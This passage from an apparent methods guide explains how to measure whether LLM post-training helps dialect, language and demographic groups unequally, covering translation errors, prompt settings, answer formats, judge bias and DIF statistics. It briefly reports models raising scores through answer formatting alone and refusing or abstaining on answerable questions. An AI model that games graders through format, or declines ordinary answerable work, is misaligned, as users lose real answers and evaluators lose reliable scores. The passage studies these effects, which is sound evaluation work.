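Using many models as examinees is much cheaper and gives enough rows to fit an item response model. Dhar and colleagues did this with their language versions of two benchmarks. Although the same models answer every form, a model may not be equally able in English and Swahili, so an evaluator has to put the languages on a common scale before testing for DIF. All their models were already instruction-tuned, so the results describe the test forms, not the effect of post-training. Models can also be too alike to be good examinees. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and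 Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of six models with human test-takers in which the models' abilities fell within a narrow range. Responses from such a group give little information about items that are far too easy or too hard for all its members.

Most evaluators will have one model to test before and after training. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through several training stages and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on *VALUE* (2022), which rewrites GLUE's inputs in African American English. Between the base checkpoint and the one after supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B fell from 68.4 to 64.0 on GLUE and rose from 56.1 to 65.6 on VALUE, a gain of 13.9 points for the dialect form relative to the standard form. The relative gains in the other two models were 4.2 and 2.9 points.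 Fine-tuning may not be the cause, because the researchers also trained the models on text from 18 varieties of English between those two checkpoints. Qwen's dialect score also ended above its standard score, which is odd, and an evaluator who saw this should check that the two averages cover the same tasks.

With two checkpoints and two forms, the response table has only four rows. Repeated answers add no new examinees, so the statistical argument has to depend on the items.

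### Recruited users and logged prompts

Each way of representing a group has a typical weakness:

| Method | Cost | Realism | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited users | High for every person | High, although the evaluator sets the tasks | Groups also differ in age, education and experience with AI |
| Logged prompts | Low, if the logs include group labels | Real needs in people's own words | Groups ask about different topics |
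| Human translation | High per item, but reusable | Good if native speakers check it | A translation can change the difficulty or the answer |
| Rule-based dialect rewriting | Close to zero per item | Mostly grammar, often exaggerated | The rules alter some dialects' questions much more than others' |
| Trait stated in the prompt | Close to zero per item | Low, since few people announce their traits | The model may react to the label itself |

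Recruiting real people doesn't isolate the trait that defines the group. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black, so the data can't separate dialect from race, although the gap persisted after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A stable difference between groups distorts a measured change in the gap less than it distorts a gap measured once, but it still matters for explaining why the change happened.

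Logged prompts are the easiest source of realistic questions, but the groups may use the model for different things. Suppose post-training raises success on programming questions from 60% to 75% for both groups and leaves health questions at 70%. If programming makes up 60% of the reference group's prompts and 20% of the focal group's, the reference group gains 9 points and the focal group gains 3. The unequal change is −6 points, even though the model improved equally for both groups on each topic. Giving the topics the same weights in both groups brings it to zero. Both numbers are worth reporting, because the first shows that the focal group benefited less from the new checkpoint and the second shows that the difference came from what its members ask about.

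Logs also leave out people who stopped using the product, so they may be missing most of a group that the earlier checkpoint served badly.

### Translation and dialect rewriting

Translating a test keeps the topics the same, but even professional translators change items by accident. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a school mathematics test that human translators put into ten languages. In the German version, a question about how many girls were not in the scouts became one about how many were. An orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost "5 times less".

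These errors produced a gap that looked like a weakness in the models. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading French number formats correctly (where 2.000 means two thousand) raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score also rose by 2 points, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

A faulty translation can still bias the estimate of unequal change even if it stays the same at both checkpoints. If 8% of the focal forms are unsolvable and the model gains 10 points on the rest, the measured gain is 9.2 points. The bias grows if the later checkpoint is better at guessing what a garbled question meant.

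Peter and colleagues found bad translations by looking for questions that most strong models failed, then had a model repeatedly retranslate each question until it became solvable. This method is fast, but it missed a German question in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", because most models inferred the intended meaning. Looking for errors only where models fail can also bias the test towards wordings that are easy for models. An evaluator who repairs forms should do so without knowing which checkpoint failed them, and should check the reference forms just as carefully.

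Test questions have rarely been translated into dialects, and paying speakers to write thousands of them is expensive. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes software that rewrites Standard American English into 50 other varieties. The software has rules for 189 grammatical features from eWAVE, a catalogue compiled by linguists. It analyses a sentence's grammar to find where a rule could apply, then rewrites those places, so that "There's some food in the fridge" becomes "It's some food in the fridge". It always applies features that linguists rate as pervasive in the dialect, and applies moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time.

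Native speakers judged about 19,000 rewritten sentences, and each of the 92 rewriting rules with enough examples was correct more than 81% of the time. Accuracy was lower for whole questions, because one question can contain several rewrites. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the changes in the Chicano English questions but only 66.1% of those in the Indian English questions.

The share of questions the software changes matters just as much. It altered 85.4% of the questions for Indian English and 21.6% for Chicano English. If post-training lowered the model's score on rewritten questions by 10 points relative to the originals, the Indian English test would show a loss of 8.5 points and the Chicano English test a loss of 2.2. A reader who compared those totals would wrongly conclude that post-training had hurt performance on Indian English about four times as much as on Chicano English. Scoring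 the altered questions separately avoids this error.

Automatic rewriting also tends to overstate how much a model's score drops. BERT, an early language model, scored 77.2 on the standard questions, 70.8 on the automatic Indian English version and 72.3 after speakers had corrected that version. The automatic version overstated the drop by almost a third. The true overstatement may be larger, because the speakers edited the software's questions rather than writing their own.

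In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza et al., 2026), native speakers, including linguists where available, re-rated eWAVE's features. Their ratings of what people use matched the catalogue's for only 34% of features. Irish reviewers objected to "thou" as archaic. The catalogue also covers only grammar, so rewriting based on it misses a dialect's vocabulary and spelling. One earlier set of rewriting instructions led a model to delete dates, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained". In a word problem, such a deletion could remove a number or condition that the answer depends on.

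Rules can also produce too little dialect. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) took markers from recorded conversations and applied them to written prose, where the rules could be applied at only 22% to 62% of the real rate. *VALUE* notes that speakers use more or fewer dialect features depending on the situation, which a fixed rate can't capture.

Rewriting sometimes fails completely, and it fails more often for some dialects than others. Painter and colleagues had about 18,400 training examples in Indian English but only 11,800 in Australian English, because more of the Australian conversions failed. If any version of a test item fails, the evaluator should drop that item from every group's set so that all the sets contain the same questions.

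### Stated and simulated traits

Adding "I am a 60-year-old woman" to a prompt is easy and leaves the rest of the question identical. But a model may respond differently to that label than to actual 60-year-old women.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Across 14.8 million prompts for medical, salary and legal advice, they measured how much each cue shifted the model's answers. These shifts correlated at 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same kind of cue, but at only 0.66 between different cues to the same race. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, which group got more favourable answers depended on the cue.

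Tests seem to find the most differences between groups when users state their traits explicitly. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran 24 comparisons across tasks and traits. They found significant differences between groups in 20 of them when the user stated the trait, in 9 when the model saw a real person's earlier conversation, and in 1 when a name appeared in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). An evaluator who used only one of these methods could find differences in most comparisons or almost none, depending on the method.

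Some researchers ask a model to answer as a member of the group. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared such answers with American opinion surveys. They split the human respondents into two halves and used one half to pick 141 clear differences between groups defined by traits such as marital status or religious attendance. In the other half, 95% of those differences went in the same direction. Base models got the direction right for between 53.5% and 69.9% of them, where guessing would get 50%. Post-training changed this rate significantly in only one of seven model families, Llama-3.1, where it rose by 16 points. The test could have missed sizeable changes in the other families. For Tülu, for example, the interval for the change ran from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17.

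In the same study, the average effect of a stated trait on the models' answers was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size after post-training. If an evaluator represents groups by labels, the gap between them can therefore grow just because the later checkpoint responds more strongly to labels. In base models, a trait's effect shrank to between 2% and 10% of its original size when the trait appeared inside a full personal profile.

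Simulated people are also unreliable for detecting DIF. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a 2026 conference paper, four models answered the CES-D, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, as men and women with various backgrounds. The answers showed DIF between the genders, but in different patterns from those in human data, so an evaluator who relied on the simulation would have revised the wrong questions. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the simulated DIF came from sampling variation rather than the wording of the questions.

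A larger comparison found similar results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees who had answered the same questions. Changing a profile's job role moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the human difference of 0.46. But on an overall measure of similarity to human data, the best model scored 0.81, no better than a statistical formula without a language model (0.82). The employees' real answers scored 0.89. The models also used much less of the rating scale than people did.

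These studies concern opinions and feelings. The closest evidence on capability is Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of an agent's success rate with real users and with one generic simulated user. On average, the two rates differed by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The simulated user said "please", "thank you" and the like about twice as often as real people. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the success rate by up to 9 points.

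Stating a user's traits is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a model treats people differently when it is told who they are. It gives weak evidence of how well the model serves those people, because it doesn't reproduce how they write, what they leave out or how they react to a confusing reply.

### Overlapping groups, missing labels and privacy

People belong to several groups at once, and a problem may affect only one combination of groups. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, the dialect gap was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those over 55. They describe the disparity as compounding with age, but they support this with separate tests within each age band, which don't show whether the gap widened. The over-55 group included only 22 speakers of African American English. If we treat each task as independent, the standard error of the 10.5-point difference between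 the two gaps is about 8.5 points, so the widening could easily be due to chance.

Combining two dialects, three age bands, two genders and three levels of education makes 36 groups. Weeber and colleagues tested one trait at a time because testing every combination would have taken too much computing. A practical compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on a specific concern, and recruit enough people for those.

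Many users in logs have no group label. Guessing labels from names is risky. Weeber and colleagues used a name only if at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records shared the relevant trait, and they still found no good name-based label for non-binary people. Guessing dialect from text isn't reliable either. Oh and colleagues found that even leading models identified English dialects correctly only about 70% of the time, and no model reached 40% for Canadian English.

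Wrong group labels usually make an unequal change look smaller than it is. If 20% of the people in each labelled group really belong to the other, a true difference of −10 points between the groups' changes appears as −6. This assumes the errors are random. If a classifier recognises only people who write in heavy dialect, the labelled group will differ from dialect speakers as a whole. The evaluator should check a sample of labels against what people say about themselves, and report users without labels as a separate group.

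Labels also create a privacy risk. A prompt may contain a medical history, and a combination of age, dialect and town may identify its author. Evaluators should ask only for the traits they plan to analyse, get consent, store the labels apart from the prompts, and withhold results for very small groups. They still need a random code for each user, because they must know which prompts came from the same person to calculate the standard errors correctly.

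Evaluators should define the groups before seeing any scores, because there are many defensible ways to divide people by age or to decide who counts as a dialect speaker. If an evaluator tests ten independent divisions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their analysis plan before they queried any model, and disclosed the two analyses they added later. In a plan for comparing checkpoints, evaluators should specify who belongs to each group, which group is the reference, which combinations of groups count, and how to handle people without labels. They should also note what the definitions hide. Oh and colleagues defined dialects by country, but for Nigerian English they recruited Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa annotators because one speaker could not represent all three groups.

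### One item in three forms

This invented item has a standard form, a dialect form and a translation:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard English | A notebook costs $4, but every second notebook costs half as much. Maya buys 6 notebooks. How much does she pay? |
| African American English | A notebook cost $4, but every second notebook cost half as much. Maya buy 6 notebooks. How much she pay? |
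| German | Ein Heft kostet 4 Dollar, aber jedes zweite Heft kostet nur halb so viel. Maya kauft 6 Hefte. Wie viel bezahlt sie? |

The answer in all three is $18, for three notebooks at $4 and three at $2. If the translator had written "jedes weitere Heft" ("each additional notebook"), the answer would have been $14, and a correct solution to the translated problem would have been marked wrong. Peter and colleagues found this mistake in MGSM.

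The dialect form drops the verb endings and the word "does", as Multi-VALUE's rules might. Without its ending, "cost" looks like a past tense, which is harmless here but would matter in a question about whether a price had changed. A speaker of the dialect should also judge whether anyone would write the question this way.

Before either checkpoint answers, the evaluator can check each set of forms as follows:

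- Have someone who hasn't seen the other forms solve each one, and confirm that the answers agree.
- Compare every number, date, name, negation and condition across the forms. A model's correct answer is not enough, because it may have guessed the intended meaning.
- Ask several speakers from the group whether they would write the question this way, and ask speakers of the standard form the same about theirs.
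- Look for hints that only one form gives, such as an added explanation or a more specific word.
- Check that currencies, units, foods and customs are equally familiar to both groups, unless the test is meant to measure that knowledge.
- Accept each group's way of writing numbers in the answers.
- Record how many items differ between the forms, and by how much.
- If one form fails a check, repair it or remove the item for every group, then freeze the wording for both checkpoints.

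## Running and scoring the checkpoints so that their answers can be compared

Scores from two checkpoints may not be comparable even when both answer the same frozen items, because a score also depends on how the evaluator prompts the model and reads its answers. A base model continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question. A chat model has learned to reply inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Either model can fail a question it is able to solve if the evaluator uses a format suited to the other.

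The first word of an answer can affect a model's score. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) used 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, to compare a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the trained model's gain without any further training.

### Settings that move a score

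The chat template alone can change a score by a few points or by dozens. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), adding it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 84.5% to 91.0% on English multiple-choice questions and from 33.5% to 80.5% on a version that used symbols. The answer format also affects scores. The base model Llama-3.1-8B got 91.5% when it wrote out the answer and 62.5% when it had to pick an option.

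Worked examples in the prompt show a model what kind of answer to give, which can help a base model that has never learned to follow instructions. The effect isn't always positive. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), eight worked examples raised one base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.7% to 73.9%, and lowered another's from 97.7% to 93.0%. (These scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds.)

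Adding examples to the prompt can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested models on 2,365 science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Llama's drop disappeared when the examples appeared as earlier chat turns instead of inside the question.

A limit on reasoning length can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. In *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), nearly all outputs contained a readable answer, but one model trained by reinforcement learning, Tülu-3-8B-RLVR, often failed to give one on hard mathematics problems when its reasoning was limited to 128 to 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The same limit can be tighter for some user groups, because many languages need more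 tokens than English to express the same thing.

The program that extracts the answer may also miss it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's outputs and in none of the next larger model's. Missing answers have different causes, and *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found two of them in one experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined on ethical grounds to judge a person "good" or "bad", while Llama 2 13B gave long explanations that contained both words.

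Finally, a model may reply in a language the user didn't ask for. One multilingual model's scores on reading tasks in Indian languages fell as the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

If a setting shifts both groups' scores by the same number of points at a checkpoint, the shift cancels out of the unequal change. It often won't be the same, though. Suppose the evaluator writes the worked examples in standard English, and they help the base model more on the standard form than on the dialect form:

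| | Standard, before | Standard, after | Dialect, before | Dialect, after | Unequal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40% | 60% | 36% | 50% | −6 points |
| Examples in standard English | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 |

Post-training has the same effect on the model in both rows. An evaluator who ran only one of them would report either a widening gap or no change.

### A protocol for both checkpoints and every group

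Li and Ni have a useful rule for deciding which settings to average over. If a published result would name the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", the evaluator should report the results for each value separately. If it wouldn't, and one value is as good as another, the evaluator should try several and average the results. When in doubt, they recommend reporting separately. They found 16 reversals like the one between Llama and Qwen among 270 comparisons, and averaging the results with and without examples would have hidden 15 of them.

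The table applies this rule to a comparison of checkpoints.

| Setting | What to do | What to check for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Run a plain prompt shared by both checkpoints, then each checkpoint's own format, and report both | Use the same template for every form |
| Worked examples | Report results with none and with a fixed number | Write the same examples in each group's form |
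| Wording of instructions, order of options | Average over a fixed set of variants | Use the same variants and option order for every form |
| Reasoning budget | Fix it high enough that the model almost never runs out | Compare the share of answers cut off |
| Answer extraction | Use one program that accepts several formats, and save the full outputs | Read a sample of the failures in every form |
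| Refusals | Record them as a category of their own | Compare rates on the same items |
| Reply language | Say in the prompt which language to use, then repeat without saying it | Count replies in the wrong language |

Of the two template conditions, the shared prompt keeps the input constant but may handicap one checkpoint, while giving each checkpoint its own format comes closer to measuring what it can do. An evaluator who searches for the best prompt should search separately for each group, on items that aren't in the test, because a prompt tuned on standard English would favour the reference group.

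The order of the options matters because models differ in which letters they favour. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two versions of one Mistral model given different kinds of preference tuning. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, the two versions got 109 and 113 right. But the first did about 30 points better where the answer was A, and the second did about 35 points better where it was C. If the correct answer were A more often in one group's form than in the other's, this preference alone could create an unequal change.

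Every setting has to be crossed with every group and both checkpoints. With two checkpoints, two forms, prompts with and without examples, and 16 combinations of wording and option order, that makes 128 runs, or 64,000 answers for 500 items. Giving each item four of the 16 combinations, the same four at both checkpoints and in both forms, cuts this to 16,000. (Treating each prompt setting as if it were a group of respondents is another way to use these runs.)

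Comparing a checkpoint with itself, using one half of the prompt variants against the other, is also useful because any unequal change that appears must come from the variants or from chance. When Li and Ni compared halves this way, their method produced a false winner 3.6% of the time, and the pooled method 18.7%.

Evaluators should record exactly which files they tested. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, first compared their trained model with the wrong earlier checkpoint. Most of the wrong checkpoint's baseline scores matched the right one's, so the mistake was visible in the saved file path but not in the scores. Correcting it changed the gain on AIME 2025 from 40.0 points to 1.5 and turned a small loss on MMLU into a gain of 9.5 points. In the same project, a scoring program became more lenient partway through, so the researchers had to rescore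 some answers and avoid comparing others on that measure.

### Usable answers and accuracy among them

A score combines how often the model gives an answer that the grader can use with how often those answers are right. If unusable answers count as wrong,

S = u × A

where S is the score, u is the share of usable answers and A is the accuracy among them. When post-training changes S, the evaluator should find out which of the two changed.

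Raj and colleagues did this for a model whose score on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, rose by 34.8 points during reinforcement learning. The final answer to each problem is supposed to go inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy among boxed answers | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy among unboxed answers | 1.5% | 11.4% |
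| Score | 51.0% | 85.8% |

To divide the gain, they multiplied the rise in boxed answers by the initial accuracy, (u₁ − u₀)A₀, which gives 33.1 points. They then multiplied the rise in accuracy by the final share of boxed answers, u₁(A₁ − A₀), which gives 1.4 points. The remaining 0.3 comes from unboxed answers that the grader accepted anyway. So 95% of the gain came from putting answers in the box. (Using the final accuracy in the first product and the initial share in the second would be just as valid, and gives about 33.7 and 0.8 points.)

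This doesn't show that the model could already solve the problems, because nobody knows how many of the unboxed answers were right. Before training, 44.8% of the answers had no box. If the earlier checkpoint boxed its answers mainly on easy problems, then 91.1% was its accuracy on mainly easy problems, and reaching 92.6% on nearly all the problems would be a real improvement in mathematics. Depending on how many unboxed answers were right at each checkpoint, the change in the share of problems solved could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 42. Raj and colleagues note that settling this would require regrading every response for its meaning, which they haven't done.

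*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored each answer three ways. Strict accuracy required the correct answer in the required wrapper, lenient accuracy ignored the wrapper, and a third rate measured how often the model used the wrapper, whether or not the answer was correct. After a short period of reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model's strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and its use of the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Longer training improved lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Early gains may therefore come mostly from formatting, even if later gains don't.

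Training on format alone can also raise a score. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model only for formatting its answers correctly, whether or not they were right. The model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 61.7% to 70.1%.

### When only one group's usable answers fall

The same split can explain an unequal change. Suppose each group has 500 items, and post-training improves accuracy among usable answers equally in both groups, but the focal group gets fewer usable answers than before:

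| Group | Usable before | Usable after | Accuracy among usable, before | Accuracy among usable, after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 96% | 96% | 62.5% | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| Focal | 96% | 80% | 62.5% | 75% | 60% | 60% |

The unequal change is −12 points, and someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the focal group did not benefit from the improvement in reasoning. If the evaluator weights the change in usable answers by the final accuracy, all 12 points come from the change in usable answers. Weighting by the initial accuracy instead attributes 10 points to usable answers and 2 to accuracy, because the gain in accuracy applies to fewer items when fewer answers are usable. It is best to report both results.

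Leaving unusable answers out of the score would hide the problem, since both groups would appear to improve from 62.5% to 75%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes refusals and unreadable answers from its scores. This does little harm there, because only 71 of 102,048 answers were affected, but in this example it would discard a fifth of the focal group's answers after post-training.

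Evaluators should next read the 100 unusable focal answers. If 75 of them contain the right solution, the later checkpoint solved 75% of the focal items, and the extraction program is at fault. If only 20 do, it solved 64%, and most of the shortfall is real. Evaluators should also read the unusable answers from the other three combinations of group and checkpoint, since correcting only the combination that looks bad would bias the result.

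Whether an answer is usable also depends on who reads it. A missing box around the final answer breaks an automatic grader but wouldn't bother a student. A refusal or a reply in the wrong language fails the student even if the model could have solved the problem. Evaluators should count refusals and wrong-language replies separately from formatting errors, and shouldn't adjust scores to remove them when measuring how well the model serves people.

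### Abstention after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can also make it less likely to commit to an answer. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models on two tests of social bias, BBQ and UnQover. BBQ has questions about short stories involving people from different groups, and "unknown" is always an answer option. It is the correct answer when the story is ambiguous, and the other stories contain the answer. UnQover's questions are similar to BBQ's ambiguous ones, but the only answer options are two people.

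On the ambiguous BBQ questions, tuning mainly replaced biased answers with "unknown". An earlier version of the study, *Bias Similarity Across Large Language Models* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024), reports that the share of biased answers replaced in nine pairs of models ranged from 9% for LLaMA 2 7B to 64% for Gemma 2 9B. On UnQover, which doesn't offer "unknown" as an option, stereotyped answers often returned, especially in small models. A drop in measured bias on BBQ can therefore mean that the model abstains more but still leans the same way when it answers.

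Abstaining can also make the remaining answers look more biased. Suppose a base model gives 55 stereotyped and 45 anti-stereotyped answers to 100 ambiguous questions. After tuning, 15 of the stereotyped answers and 25 of the anti-stereotyped ones become "unknown", which leaves 40 stereotyped and 20 anti-stereotyped answers. The stereotyped share of the remaining answers rises from 55% to 67%, even though the number of stereotyped answers has fallen. Jeong and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in LLaMA 3.2 3B.

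Most questions in a capability test have an answer, so abstaining on them is an error. Google's Gemini models scored poorly on the answerable BBQ questions largely because they chose "unknown" too often. If a later checkpoint abstains more on one group's questions, perhaps because they mention a sensitive trait, that group's score will fall even if the model could answer correctly. An evaluator can record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, then repeat the questions the model abstained on with an instruction to choose. The repeat helps to show what the model can do, although users will get the behavior recorded in the original run.

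### Bias in the grader

Open-ended answers need a grader, often another language model, called a judge. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions and rewrote each in three styles without changing the content. They told two judges to ignore grammar and informal language. On essays, LLaMA 3.3 70B still deducted an average of 1.90 points out of 10 for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, and Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20 and 0.90. The deductions for mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero, so a test with fixed answers is safer from this bias. The study used only 20 essays, all written by the researchers, so the exact deductions may differ on other material.

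Other studies found similar penalties for dialect. All 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than matched texts in standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score answers during preference tuning, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English.

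Judges can also be too generous. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew versions scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than Italian or French ones. The usual check, whether the judge picks the better of two answers, didn't reveal this. One reward model picked correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with the same pass mark for both languages it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found that presenting a pair of answers in Chinese or a mixture of languages changed 10.7% to 14.4% of judges' choices, but the changes didn't consistently favour English. An evaluator therefore can't assume which group a judge will favour.

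A judge's bias can make scores change unequally across groups even if the bias stays constant. Suppose the earlier checkpoint answers everyone in standard English, while the later one answers dialect speakers in their own dialect. Every answer deserves 7 out of 10, but the judge deducts 1.2 points for dialect. The dialect group then appears to lose 1.2 points, only because the later checkpoint switched to their dialect.

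#### Rewrites and blind human grading

An evaluator can test whether the judge favors one group's style by taking a sample of answers from both checkpoints and having speakers rewrite each one in the other group's style without changing its content. A second speaker confirms that the meaning is the same, and the judge then grades both versions without being told that they are a pair. The average difference in grades within pairs estimates the judge's bias. Estimating the bias separately for each checkpoint shows whether it depends on the checkpoint's style.

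People should also grade a random sample of the original answers from every combination of group and checkpoint, without seeing the group, the checkpoint or the judge's mark. Suppose the judge's mark minus the human mark averages −0.2 in three of the combinations and −1.1 for the dialect group after post-training. The judge has then contributed about −0.9 points to the unequal change. This comparison is necessary when the groups' answers may really differ in quality. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), which concerns English tests for non-native speakers, describes an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human raters with all four language groups, most of all with German speakers. The average marks alone couldn't have shown this leniency, because the groups also differ in how well they write English.

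*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a design that hides group labels from the judge, then compares its marks across groups for answers that people had rated equally good. This applies the logic of differential item functioning (DIF) to the grader. Hiding the labels doesn't hide the dialect, however, and human graders can react to dialect too. Some of the human graders should therefore speak the dialect, and the evaluator should check whether their marks match those of the other graders.

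The same judge needs to grade both checkpoints. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 2,377 essays. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer judge, the average mark shifted, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Repeating the same judge's grading made its marks more stable but not more accurate. Judges can also return unreadable verdicts. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that the rate of these varies with language and prompt, so evaluators should calculate a usable rate for the judge as well.

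#### Item response models of judges

Item response models can separate a judge's severity from the quality of the answers. The many-facet Rasch model extends the one-parameter model to marks on a scale. In the version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the log-odds that a judge gives the higher of two neighbouring marks are

θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is now the quality of the answer, ρ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, such as clarity, and τ the difficulty of moving from the lower mark to the higher one. To test for bias, the evaluator adds a term for extra severity towards one group's answers. With θ = 1.0, ρ = 0.2, δ = 0 and τ = 0.3, the chance of the higher mark is 62%. Extra severity of 0.7 towards dialect lowers it to 45%.

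The model can estimate this for several judges at once in logits, which makes it easier to compare judges that use different parts of the scale. But if every judge is equally harsh on dialect, the model will treat the dialect answers as worse. The rewrites solve this problem because the evaluator can give both versions of an answer the same θ, so any consistent difference between the two versions' marks must come from the judges.

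Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a related statistical model to check whether judges are consistent enough to use. They made trivial changes to the grading prompt, such as typos and line breaks, and their model treated the quality of each answer as fixed across these changes. None of the seven judges was acceptably consistent on every criterion. When the judges rated whether a line of dialogue was understandable, only 34% to 53% of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences, well below the conventional minimum of 70%. A judge that fails this check is too noisy to detect a small unequal change, but passing it isn't evidence of fairness, because a judge can consistently mark down dialect.

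## Testing single items for differential functioning

Even with fair settings and a fair grader, individual items can put one group at a disadvantage, for instance because the later checkpoint misreads a dialect phrase. To test an item for differential item functioning (DIF), an evaluator compares results on that item between users from the two groups who did equally well on the whole test.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

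The most widely used method began in medicine. Mantel and Haenszel devised it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. The evaluator takes one item at a time:

1. Sort the users into bands by test score, so that each band holds people of similar ability from both groups.
2. In each band, count the right answers (A) and wrong answers (B) in the reference group, and the right answers (C) and wrong answers (D) in the focal group. N is the number of people in the band.
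3. Pool the bands into one odds ratio, α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N).
4. Convert it to an index, Δ = −2.35 ln α.
5. Assign the item to class A, B or C.

Suppose 600 people, 300 from each of two groups, take a test by working with a model. In each group, 150 people work with the earlier checkpoint and the other 150 with the later one. At each checkpoint, the evaluator divides people into low, middle and high score bands. For simplicity, each band has 50 people from each group. The table shows how many of each 50 got one item right.

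| Score band | Reference, before | Focal, before | Reference, after | Focal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 19 | 30 | 22 |
| High | 35 | 33 | 45 | 38 |

Before post-training, the odds ratio is

α = (10×41 + 20×31 + 35×17) / (40×9 + 30×19 + 15×33) = 1625 / 1425 = 1.14

The N's cancel because every band has 100 people. After post-training, α is 1980 / 980 = 2.02, so a reference user's odds of success are about twice those of a focal user in the same band.

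The usual significance test compares the reference group's right answers with the number expected if the item had no DIF. After post-training, the two groups together gave 160 right answers. Because they are equally large in every band, the reference group should have given about 80 of them. It gave 90, and the chance of a gap at least that large without DIF is about 1.3%. At the earlier checkpoint, it gave 65 when 63 were expected, a difference well within chance.

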